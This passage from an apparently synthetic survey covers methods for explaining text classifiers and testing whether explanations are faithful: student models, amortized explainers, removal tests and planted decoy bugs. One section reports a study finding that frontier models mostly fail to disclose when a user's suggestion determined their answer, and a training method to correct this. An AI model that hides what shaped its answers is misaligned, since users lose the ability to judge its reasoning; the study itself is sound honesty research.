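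Kumar and colleagues tested the word scores on the 49 development texts that the teacher got wrong. They masked words in order of score, highest first, until the label changed or they reached a limit, and recorded how many labels changed and how many words it took. Every method beat random scores. Influence scores did worse than LIME. The unlike ratios were competitive with LIME, and so was a hybrid that used influence scores only where the ratios were uninformative. Kumar and colleagues consider this a good result, because LIME queries the teacher about each test text, whereas MOXIE had seen only training texts. But each of the 49 texts accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

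Influence scores can be calculated without a student, so the student's weak result on them matters less. To score a text of n words, the student runs its context processor n times, while leaving out each word in turn takes n + 1 runs of the teacher. When the teacher is also a RoBERTa-base model, the two methods take about the same amount of compute, and leaving words out gives the exact values that the student estimates. Training a student makes more sense for questions about replacement words, where the exact answer takes thousands of runs.

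Counterfactuals test the student on such questions. For 580 of the 872 development texts, the student predicted at least one single-word change that would flip the label, in a total of 1,823 contexts. The teacher then ran on up to ten of the most confident suggestions for each context, and in the median context 90% of them flipped the label. Without the limit of ten, the median context had 72 suggestions, and only 63.41% of them flipped the label.

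This drop is probably a better guide to the student's reliability than the 89.24% agreement. The agreement test uses words that reviewers wrote in those sentences, like the data the student was trained on, whereas most counterfactuals put a word somewhere it has never appeared. The test also doesn't measure how many counterfactuals the student missed, since it counts only contexts where the student suggested something. These problems are minor for a developer, because checking ten suggestions takes ten runs of the teacher, and one confirmed example is enough to show how the classifier behaves on that sentence.

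### Checking the bias result

Kumar and colleagues used bias queries to look for prejudice against words for LGBTQ people. For example, swapping "straight" for "lesbian" shouldn't change the sentiment of a film review. They started with 81,435 places in the training texts where an adjective occurs and filtered them down to 29,885. They kept only contexts where the teacher labeled the original text positive. They removed those where the student predicted a negative label for some word of strong praise, such as "marvelous", and a positive one for some word of strong criticism, such as "dreadful", because negation probably reverses the meaning there. They also removed contexts where no adjective would change the label.

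The student predicted a positive label with "straight" and a negative one with "lesbian" in 709 of the remaining contexts, and the reverse in 18. One query took less than a second on a single GPU, about 450 times faster than with the teacher.

When the teacher ran on the 709 contexts, it agreed with the student on 65.16% of the "straight" versions (462 contexts) and 75.88% of the "lesbian" versions (538 contexts). The bias exists only where both of the student's predictions are right for the same context. That is true of at least 291 contexts, if the errors overlap as little as possible, and at most 462. So the teacher confirms between 41% and 65% of the student's cases.

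The same calculation applies to the 100 contexts in which the student was most confident:

| Word compared with "straight" | Teacher agrees: positive with "straight" | Teacher agrees: negative with the other word | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| lesbian | 67 | 90 | 57 to 67 |
| gay | 61 | 93 | 54 to 61 |
| bisexual | 68 | 82 | 50 to 68 |
| transsexual | 69 | 85 | 54 to 69 |

For "queer", the student found no such contexts, which Kumar and colleagues put down to the word's other meanings.

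At least 291 confirmed contexts are good evidence that the classifier has a problem. The evidence that the bias runs mainly in one direction is weaker, because the 709 and the 18 are both the student's counts. Kumar and colleagues report no check of the 18 or of the contexts that the student did not select. Many of the sentences are also strange, such as the published example "almost every lesbian facet of production". A classifier's label for a phrase that nobody would write may be weak evidence of how it treats real reviews.

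If the student takes under a second and is 450 times faster than the teacher, the teacher needs at most seven and a half minutes to compute the exact answer. For a single pair of words, a developer is better off waiting for the teacher. The student becomes useful when there are hundreds of pairs to screen. The developer can then use the teacher to confirm the worst cases.

### What a developer could do with it

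MOXIE suits the "movie" bug better than scores for single texts do, because one query comparing "movie" with "film" covers every stored context. The developer still has to suspect the word or screen the whole vocabulary. Nobody has shown that the student would reproduce a planted bug, since Kumar and colleagues tested it only on ordinary classifiers.

The student also needs the teacher's internal vectors and last layer. Each query changes one word or phrase, so a rule that depends on two separate words could go unnoticed. All the experiments used short English sentences from film reviews.

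Kumar and colleagues argue that MOXIE's main advantage is that it makes testable predictions. The counterfactual and bias results support this, because checking the predictions against the teacher showed which were wrong and how often. These results are evidence about whether the student describes the teacher correctly. Kumar and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a bug with MOXIE, although in a separate user study, a much simpler linear model trained to imitate BERT did help people.

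### Other explainers trained once and reused

MOXIE belongs to a larger family of methods that train an explanation model once and then explain each new text in a single pass. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early one, L2X. L2X picks a fixed number of words, k, that together carry as much information as possible about the classifier's output. It trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole text and chooses k words, and a predictor uses only those words to predict the classifier's output. Training adjusts both networks to make that prediction more accurate.

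They tested it on an IMDB classifier with k = 10, selecting ten words from reviews that average 231 words. When all but the ten selected words were blanked out, the classifier gave 90.8% of reviews their original label. Crowd workers also labeled 500 reviews after seeing only the ten words from each. Excluding reviews they judged neutral, their labels matched the classifier's 84.4% of the time.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a serious flaw in training the two networks together. They set L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time. The value of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the position of the pixel, which the predictor had learned to decode. A selector for film reviews could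 do the same by choosing a comma for every negative review and "the" for every positive one.

The IMDB figures don't seem to come from such a code. The 90.8% is the original classifier's agreement with itself, and neither that classifier nor the crowd workers had a chance to learn a code.

Joint training also tends to produce explanations that omit inputs whose only role is to determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts whether the patient will die, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be the best predictor. The selector can read the blood test, select the right scan, and leave the blood test out of the explanation. Jethani and colleagues instead train the predictor separately on randomly chosen inputs, so that it doesn't learn to extract information from which inputs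 were chosen. MOXIE also avoids the coding problem, because its target, z − z′, is a fixed measurement of the teacher.

Other explainers predict Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could arrive. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output them without ever calculating the correct values for comparison. Let φᵢ be the network's score for input i. For a randomly chosen subset S of the inputs, the training loss is

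[ f(S) − f(empty) − Σ φᵢ over i in S ]²

and the scores must add up to f(all) − f(empty). The subsets follow a particular distribution under which the best possible scores are exactly the Shapley values. For "not good", the subsets are the two single words, so the loss is (−0.5 − φ_not)² + (2 − φ_good)², and the scores must add up to −2. The smallest loss is at φ_not = −2.25 and φ_good = +0.25, the same values as the average over both orders gave.

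On three tabular datasets, the usual sampling method needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy from a single pass. But Jethani and colleagues tested only tables and images, and text has turned out to be harder. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, adapted FastSHAP to BERT classifiers. FastSHAP's word rankings had a correlation of 0.18 with reference Shapley values on Yelp restaurant reviews and 0.23 on the sentence pairs of MNLI. They attribute the low correlations to memory limits, which allowed 32 masked copies of each text during training.

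Yang and colleagues' own explainer learns from precomputed scores instead. Ordinary sampled scores are too noisy to learn from. With 200 samples per review, two runs that differed only in their random seed produced rankings with a correlation of 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words. Yang and colleagues therefore used a slower sampler, which took 184 seconds per review, and trained a BERT model to predict its scores. The model's predictions had a correlation with the reference scores of 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. It produced a new explanation in less than 0.05 seconds, compared with 3.47 seconds for the 200-sample method. An explainer trained on Yelp also transferred to SST-2, with a correlation of about 0.50, though Yang and colleagues advise against using it on a new kind of text without checking it first.

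This approach requires a lot of computation before it produces its first explanation. At 184 seconds per review, scoring the 25,000 Yelp reviews amounts to about 53 days on one GPU. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance, but scoring them still takes about 11 days, and each new classifier needs its own set of scored reviews. *Learn to Rank* (2026) calculates when training an explainer saves time overall for an image classifier. Its explainer took 4.5 hours to train on four GPUs and had to produce between about 1,200 and 19,000 explanations before the total time fell below that of methods without training.

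A more worrying limitation for debugging is that a trained explainer learns what usually matters. Yang and colleagues point out that theirs may miss important words that occur rarely, and a shortcut word can easily be rare. They suggest starting from the explainer's scores and refining them with a few samples from the text at hand. Five samples raised the correlation on Yelp from 0.61 to 0.71, but five samples without the explainer already reached 0.69, so the explainer added little once there was time to query the classifier.

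*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method for large language models that learns far fewer parameters and reuses them across tasks. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently when the model generates the next one. AT2 learns one coefficient per head and scores a token by adding up the attention it receives from each head, weighted by that head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of 2,000 training inputs, 32 times each, and fits the coefficients to the effect on the model's output, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new input then takes less than half the time of one run, and the results were about as good as those of methods that run the model many times per input. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those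 learned from the task itself. Like MOXIE, AT2 needs access to the model's internals.

### Language models that report their own influences

A language model can also learn to describe in words how part of an input influences an answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" added, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results. The copy correctly predicted both whether the answer changed and the new answer in 83.4% of cases, up from 8.9% before training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to predict Qwen3-8B's answers, reached only 58.1%.

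Li and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A less striking explanation for this task is that a copy of Qwen has the same knowledge as Qwen, which helps it predict what Qwen would answer without the hint, even if it observes nothing about its own computation.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) studied whether models' replies disclose when supplied information has determined an answer. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and the model answers X. The user has independent confirmation if the model would have answered X anyway, but has learned nothing if it did so only because of the suggestion, and the reply can look identical in both cases.

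To determine whether a suggestion influenced an answer, Zhou and colleagues generate four more answers without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the four does. They count it as non-influential if the original answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the four do. They discard cases where exactly two of the four match.

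Their training method, CREDIT, uses these labels as follows:

1. The model answers a question that comes with some outside information, and ends with a line stating what it relied on.
2. The four answers without the information determine whether it was influential.
3. A program rewrites only the last line, to name the information if it was influential and to state "none" otherwise. The reasoning and the answer stay as they were.
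4. The model trains on its own corrected responses.

The training data cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. No person has to label anything.

Zhou and colleagues measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50. Without special training, eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Most of them left the influence out. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged an influential suggestion in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini instead over-credited suggestions, citing them in 71% of influential cases and 65% of non-influential ones.

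CREDIT raised the scores of four open models on the main test set from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On a larger set, also used to test the frontier models, the three main trained models scored about 0.80. Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50 after training on shuffled labels, so the improvement doesn't come from learning the format of the last line. When the model was trained instead to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it did so fairly well, scoring 0.74, but its final answers stayed at 0.50.

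The headline figures need some care, because a rule that requires no training does almost as well. The rule credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and it scores 0.76 to 0.89 because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. Among answers that match the suggestion, the rule scores 0.50 by construction. These answers are therefore a better measure of what CREDIT adds, and on them the three main models still improved clearly, from 0.49–0.68 to 0.74–0.82.

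How well the training transfers depends on which types of information it covers. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, which it hadn't seen in training, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. When it was trained on user suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. When it was trained on all four types, it still made errors in 339 of 2,121 responses. In 48 of the 50 false attributions that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model had credited information it didn't need.

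CREDIT and MOXIE both learn from what happens when part of the input is removed, and both produce statements that anyone can check by running the model again. CREDIT works with pieces of information such as a passage or a suggestion, so it can't show that a classifier responds to the word "movie". Its definition of influence also misses information that supports an answer the model would have given anyway, just as masking one word of praise may change nothing when two others remain. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with these statements. For high-stakes uses, they recommend running the model again without each piece of information in turn, which remains the reference standard but requires another run for every piece.

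## Checking that the scores describe the model

Running a model again without part of its input is also the usual way to test word scores. If a method ranks the words of a review correctly, removing the top-ranked words should change the classifier's output more than removing other words. This test needs only a ranking, so it works for any scoring method, whereas MOXIE's agreement test applies only to a student model that predicts labels.

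### Two removal tests

The two most common removal tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that justify each label. Let p(x) be the classifier's probability for the label it gave text x, and let r be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

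A high comprehensiveness score means the classifier lost much of its confidence without the top words. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the top words alone produce nearly the same confidence as the full text.

Suppose a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and gives "gorgeous seductive" 0.72. Sufficiency is the difference, 0.06, which is good. To measure comprehensiveness, the developer removes those two words and runs the classifier on "a witty movie". If that still scores 0.75, comprehensiveness is only 0.03. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" are enough for the prediction, but other words also support it, and an explanation that names only those two omits the others.

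Both scores depend on how many words count as "top", so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and also report scores for random rankings. On movie reviews, LIME scored better than random rankings on both comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.058) and sufficiency (0.093 against 0.330). On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with human-marked words, ranking words by the model's attention weights gave a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random rankings.

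### Texts the classifier has never seen

A classifier trained on whole sentences has had no training on fragments like "gorgeous seductive", or on sentences in which four out of five words are mask tokens. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The output may change because the text is unusual, even if the missing words had little influence. Masking every word doesn't return a classifier to a neutral state either. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way. When they then masked every word, it did worse than always guessing the most common label.

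Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores computed by replacing words can depend on a classifier's random starting weights and training settings, when readers expect them to reflect what it learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the output for the word with the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The output for the mask token depends largely on the starting weights and training settings, so explanations of the same word could differ between two equally accurate classifiers for reasons unrelated to what they learned about it. A more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because the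 text lost information or because it became strange. The paper finds this objection too weak, on the grounds that for one particular trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the change.

Hase and colleagues measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the way words are removed. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of removing them. Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy came only from the method. Using the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to the missing positions, usually reduced accuracy least. On SST-2, BERT lost up to 10.45 more points of accuracy with the token embeddings set to zero than with the mask token. RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 more points with the tokens deleted than with attention to them blocked.

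They then trained classifiers on both full and reduced texts by adding to each batch a copy of every text with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. The faithfulness scores also changed. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, a search that keeps the best of many random word sets reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary classifiers but only 31.6 on those trained with reduced texts.

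Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that strange inputs inflate the scores of ordinary classifiers. They are probably partly right, but the scores may also fall because training on reduced texts teaches a classifier to classify a text from whatever words remain. Removing any particular set of words should then change its output less.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives stronger evidence that the scores can mislead. Its method adds a step that detects whether an input is a full text or a reduced one, and changes the output only for reduced ones. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, while the classifier's performance on the task stayed the same. But the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.05 to 0.65, so LIME's words scored hardly better than random ones.

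### Beating random words

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) base their whole test on comparing explanations with random words. They criticise ERASER for not showing whether an explanation beats random words, which is a little unfair, since DeYoung and colleagues do report averages for random rankings. ICE goes further by comparing each text's explanation with random word sets of the same size, and by repeating the comparison with a second way of removing words (a second "intervention operator").

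The test keeps the top words, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction survives. Basu and Chakraborty call this normalized score retention:

retention = [ s(reduced text) − s(empty text) ] / [ s(full text) − s(empty text) ]

Here s is the model's score for the label. Retention is 1 when the top words score the same as the full text, and 0 when they score the same as an empty one. If the empty text scores higher than the full text, the denominator is negative and the formula ranks word sets in reverse, so a developer should set such texts aside.

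In their worked example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78, an empty text scores 0.50, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72:

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

The other operator fills the gaps with words drawn from other texts, excluding a list of words that reveal the label. This gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention falls to 0.39.

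ICE then draws 50 random sets of two words and calculates their retention in the same way. The share of random sets that the explanation beats is its win rate. In the example, it beats 46 of the 50 under deletion, a win rate of 92%, and 34 under replacement, or 68%. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

Under deletion this is 5/51, or about 0.098, and under replacement it is 17/51, or about 0.33. Basu and Chakraborty describe the 92% as strong faithfulness, but their own formula gives a value only just below their significance threshold of 0.10, without any correction for testing many texts.

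This win rate is about as high as a sentence this short allows. Five words make only ten pairs, and the procedure can draw the pair under test. Fifty draws would include "gorgeous" and "seductive" about five times, and each of these ties counts as a loss, so even the best possible pair would have an expected win rate of about 90%. A developer can't learn much from one short text, and the main results average the win rate over 500 texts per dataset.

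### What changes with the operator

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News, a dataset of news topics. They ranked words by attention or by gradient and kept the top 20%. On their scale, an average win rate above 60% is faithful, 55% to 60% is weakly faithful, 50% to 55% is near random, and anything lower is worse than random. For attention, changing the operator moved the result across the 55% line in 5 of 28 comparisons:

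| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 is exceptional, since the median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. The gradient ranking's win rate for Llama 3.2 on the same dataset barely moved, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so replacement does not simply break this model. A developer who tested only with deletion would conclude that both rankings were faithful and that attention was slightly better.

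Neither operator is always stricter. On IMDB, replacement gave higher win rates for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, while replacement at least keeps its length.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and ranking method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. Some clearly failed, such as GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, at 29.5%. On "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", Llama 3.1's gradients selected the word "a", which beat none of the random sets under either operator. But nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50%. Because ICE counts ties as losses, a random ranking would also score somewhat below 50% when ties are common, so these nine are weak evidence that an explanation is worse than random.

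Other settings besides the operator also change the result. Basu and Chakraborty tried five wordings of the SST-2 prompt on GPT-2, and the win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%, a much wider range than either SST-2 gap in the table. For GPT-2's attention on French reviews, they report 15.8% in the main results but 49.0% in a separate analysis of how many words to keep, although both keep 20% of the words. This difference suggests that the choice of texts or some other detail also matters. A developer should therefore be wary of applying any published win rate to another system.

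The results for BERT are more relevant to ordinary text classifiers. Basu and Chakraborty tested four methods on 500 texts per dataset, with 100 random sets for each text, and counted the texts on which each method did significantly better than random. On SST-2, LIME did so on 11.4% of texts and the other three methods on none. On IMDB, gradients did so on 57.4% and attention on 33.2%, while LIME and integrated gradients did so on none.

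The zeros are less bad than they look, because a method that clearly beat random words on 40 of the 500 texts would still be reported as 0%. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so after the correction for testing 500 texts, either at least 50 texts count as significant or none do. Still, the reversal between the two datasets supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to judge a method on a particular model and kind of text.

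### Do faithful explanations look right?

Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation on e-SNLI between how well explanations match human judgement and how faithful they are. For each text, they measured the overlap between the model's top words and the words that annotators had marked, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either. They then correlated the overlap with the win rate for three models and two ranking methods, using 351 to 493 texts each time. All six correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04, which suggests that developers can't replace the removal tests by comparing highlights with human annotations.

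A weak relationship may still exist. With samples of this size, the test would detect a correlation of 0.14 only about 80% of the time, and would miss smaller ones more often. Both measurements are also noisy, because the top 20% of a short sentence pair is only a few words, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. GPT-2 is also a poor model for this question. In the prompt experiments, it got 31% of e-SNLI pairs right with the standard prompt, about the same as guessing among three labels, so we have little reason to expect its influential words to match human reasons. The other two models gave the same result, but all the evidence comes from one dataset.

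Earlier results were similar. On the movie reviews in ERASER, attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, so choosing the method that agreed better with people would have meant choosing the one whose top words mattered less to the model.

### Other ways to make the test fair

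ICE leaves the classifier unchanged and compares its outputs on equally damaged texts. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the scores describe the classifier in use. Other researchers change the classifier or control how much of the text the test removes, and their tests measure slightly different things.

One early solution, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-scoring words from the training data and trains a new classifier on what is left, so texts with missing words are no longer unlike its training data. If accuracy falls further than it does after deleting random words, the top words carried information about the label that the rest of the text lacks. If accuracy stays high, the ranking may be wrong, or the original classifier may have relied on those words while the new one learned to use others that carry the same information. One drawback is that each scoring method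 needs its own round of training. Another is that the positions of the deleted words can reveal the label, since a method might delete words from different positions in positive and negative reviews.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the repeated training and the leaked labels by fine-tuning one copy of the classifier on texts with randomly chosen words masked. The test never removes a larger share of a text than was masked in training. If that limit is a share β of the text's n words, and the explanation selects s words, the test removes at most βn of those s words, chosen at random. For a 20-word sentence with β = 0.1 and four selected words, it removes two of the four and averages the results over different choices.

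Zheng and colleagues checked the test itself by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. On one set of image explanations, the ordinary removal test ranked the versions almost backwards, with a correlation of 0.81 where −1 would be correct, while F-Fidelity reached −0.60. On SST-2 with an LSTM, however, the ordinary test already ranked them perfectly, so the case for using F-Fidelity on text is much weaker than for images.

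F-Fidelity tests whether the scores are faithful to a copy of the classifier that has been fine-tuned on masked texts so that it can cope with missing words. Using this test for debugging also assumes that the copy still has the bug. Fine-tuning could plausibly weaken a shortcut that depends on one word, because masking often removes that word.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) addresses a different source of unfairness. Some tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, instead of keeping a fixed number of top words. These tests keep more of the text for methods that give higher scores overall. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps 2.4 words on average for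 the first method and only 1.56 for the second, so the first will tend to look more sufficient.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σ sᵢ^α = π

In this example, squaring the first method's scores gives the second method's, and the difference disappears. Huang and Chan repeat the test for many values of π, which shows whether a method finds a few decisive words or spreads its scores over many useful ones. They run it both with the model's attention recomputed after words are removed and with the attention fixed at its values for the full text.

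This makes it fair to compare two scoring methods when both keep the same amount of text, but the texts are still just as strange. Their test removes a word by setting its embedding to zero, which was one of the more damaging ways to remove words in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

The most thorough solution is to train the classifier on masked texts from the start. Madsen and colleagues mask a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in half of the texts in each training batch. Accuracy on full texts did not fall on any of their 16 datasets. They then use a statistical test to check whether masked texts still produce unusual values inside the network. This test can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

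The test masks a scoring method's highest-ranked words a few at a time, recalculates the scores after each step, and compares the loss of accuracy with that from random masking. On SST-2, leaving one out scored 51.6 on this test, integrated gradients 31.8 and the gradient norm 12.2. Gradient times input scored −3.7, which is worse than random masking. Leaving one out has an advantage here because it also calculates its scores by masking words.

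This shows whether the scores are faithful for the classifier that people will actually use, which is the most important question for debugging. But the developer has to plan for it before training, so it doesn't help with a classifier that someone has already trained in the ordinary way.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea to pre-training. Its model, Steerling-8B, trains by filling in masked words, so it sees the mask token throughout training. The paper defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores must predict what happens when the input is changed, and the model must have trained on inputs changed in that way. Masked training meets the second condition for single masked words, but it doesn't guarantee the first.

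Steerling's word scores are integrated gradients that start from the mask token. Masked training covers the two ends of the path from mask to word, but not the points between them, which are mixtures of the two embeddings. The paper nevertheless describes the whole path as a series of states the model was trained on. Its four interpretability measures all concern a separate part of the model that represents human-readable concepts, so they give no evidence about whether the word scores predict the effect of masking a word.

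### A checking procedure

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two operators, comparing with random words, and treating disagreement between operators as real uncertainty. With some changes to deal with the problems above, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Use the exact classifier that will be deployed, including its prompt if it is a language model, on several hundred texts of the kind it will receive.
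2. Remove random words with each operator and see how the output changes. For BERT, masking and deletion are reasonable choices. Drop an operator if the output is nearly the same whichever words remain, because most comparisons will then be ties.
3. Calculate both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A method that does well at only one of these sizes has weak support.
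4. Do the same for at least 100 random word sets of equal size per text, excluding the set under test and counting a tie as half a win.
5. Average the win rates over all texts and calculate a confidence interval. To draw conclusions about individual texts, use many more random sets, since 50 sets can't give a p-value below about 0.02.
6. Rely on the scores only if they clearly beat random words under both operators. If the operators disagree, report both results.

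An explanation can beat randomly chosen words and still miss part of what the classifier learned. Suppose a classifier has learned what "gorgeous" and "seductive" mean, but has also learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. An explanation that highlights only the two adjectives could easily pass the sufficiency test, because the classifier keeps most of its confidence when given only those words. The comprehensiveness test is more likely to show that something is missing, since removing the adjectives leaves "a witty movie", which would still get a high score. But the developer couldn't tell from the test result whether "witty" or "movie" was responsible.

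Even scores that pass every test may not help anyone find the "movie" bug, since most texts don't contain the word. As Basu and Chakraborty warn, a model may rely on a spurious correlation, and its explanations will pass a removal test without any sign that something is wrong. The test also can't show which of two passing methods would expose the fault, because nobody knows the correct ranking of words for a naturally trained classifier. If researchers plant a shortcut, they know which word should rank first and can compare the methods on that basis.

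## Planting a bug whose presence can be proved

A planted shortcut works as a test only if the classifier has learned it. If it hasn't, a scoring method that ignores the planted word may be describing the classifier correctly, and people who search for the bug have nothing to find. Idahl and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations paid too little attention to this problem and to how long a search takes. They think a test of debugging utility needs a model with a verified bug and has to measure how fast people find it.

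Idahl and colleagues made this case in a six-page proposal at a 2021 workshop. Their only experiment was a small demonstration in which they planted two bugs in BERT and used integrated gradients to highlight five example sentences. They did not compare explanation methods or recruit participants, so they argue for a way to test explanations but offer no evidence about which ones work.

### Four kinds of evaluation

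Idahl and colleagues sort earlier evaluations into four setups:

1. Identify and trust: people see the predictions and explanations of a model with a known bug, while a control group sees only the predictions. Researchers record whether people can name the wrong reason behind the predictions, and whether they would trust the model in real use.
2. Compare two models: people see explanations from two models with similar validation accuracy, only one of which has the bug. Researchers count how often people prefer the sound one.
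3. Identify and improve: people look at a buggy model's explanations and mark words that it should ignore. Researchers change the model accordingly and measure how much its test performance improves.
4. Find contaminated data: researchers corrupt some of the training data, for example by flipping 10% of the labels. They count how many corrupted examples an explanation method uncovers, and how much the model improves once those labels are corrected.

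Explanations that help people choose between classifiers don't necessarily help them find or repair bugs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from the raw posts and scored 94.0% on its test set. The other had learned from a cleaned version and scored 88.6%, but it did better on newly collected web pages, scoring 69.0% to the first classifier's 57.3%. Someone who sees "Posting", a word from the message headers, highlighted in an explanation of the first classifier can choose correctly without knowing what is wrong with the second or how to repair either.

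The third setup also tests the person and the repair method together. If the model doesn't improve, the person may have missed the fault, or the repair method may have failed to remove it. The fourth suits explanations that list influential training examples, so it provides little evidence about word scores.

### Measuring a decoy

All four setups need a bug that the researchers already know about. One way to create such a bug is to damage the model itself. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) test faults in a model's parameters, among other defects. Idahl and colleagues object that such damage makes predictions wrong, so it shows up in ordinary accuracy figures and nobody needs an explanation to find it. They prefer decoys, which are shortcuts planted in the training data, because a model that learns one still gives right answers on similar data.

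They describe a decoy d with three quantities. Let X be the set of all texts and X_d the texts that contain the decoy:

applicability = number of texts in X_d

productivity = (number of texts in X_d with their most common label) / applicability

decoy coverage = applicability / number of texts in X

In an invented collection of 1,000 film reviews, half are positive, and the word "movie" occurs in 22 positive reviews and 18 negative ones. A researcher can turn "movie" into a decoy by deleting those 18 negative reviews, or can instead add the word "text" to every positive review.

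| Dataset and word | Applicability | Productivity | Decoy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "movie" | 40 | 22/40 = 0.55 | 40/1,000 = 4.0% |
| After deleting 18 reviews, "movie" | 22 | 22/22 = 1 | 22/982 = 2.2% |
| After adding "text" to positive reviews, "text" | 500 | 500/500 = 1 | 500/1,000 = 50% |

Productivity is informative only when compared with the label's overall share, and only when the word's applicability is more than a few. Any word that occurs in only one text has a productivity of 1, and if 90% of the reviews were positive, an irrelevant word would have a productivity of about 0.9.

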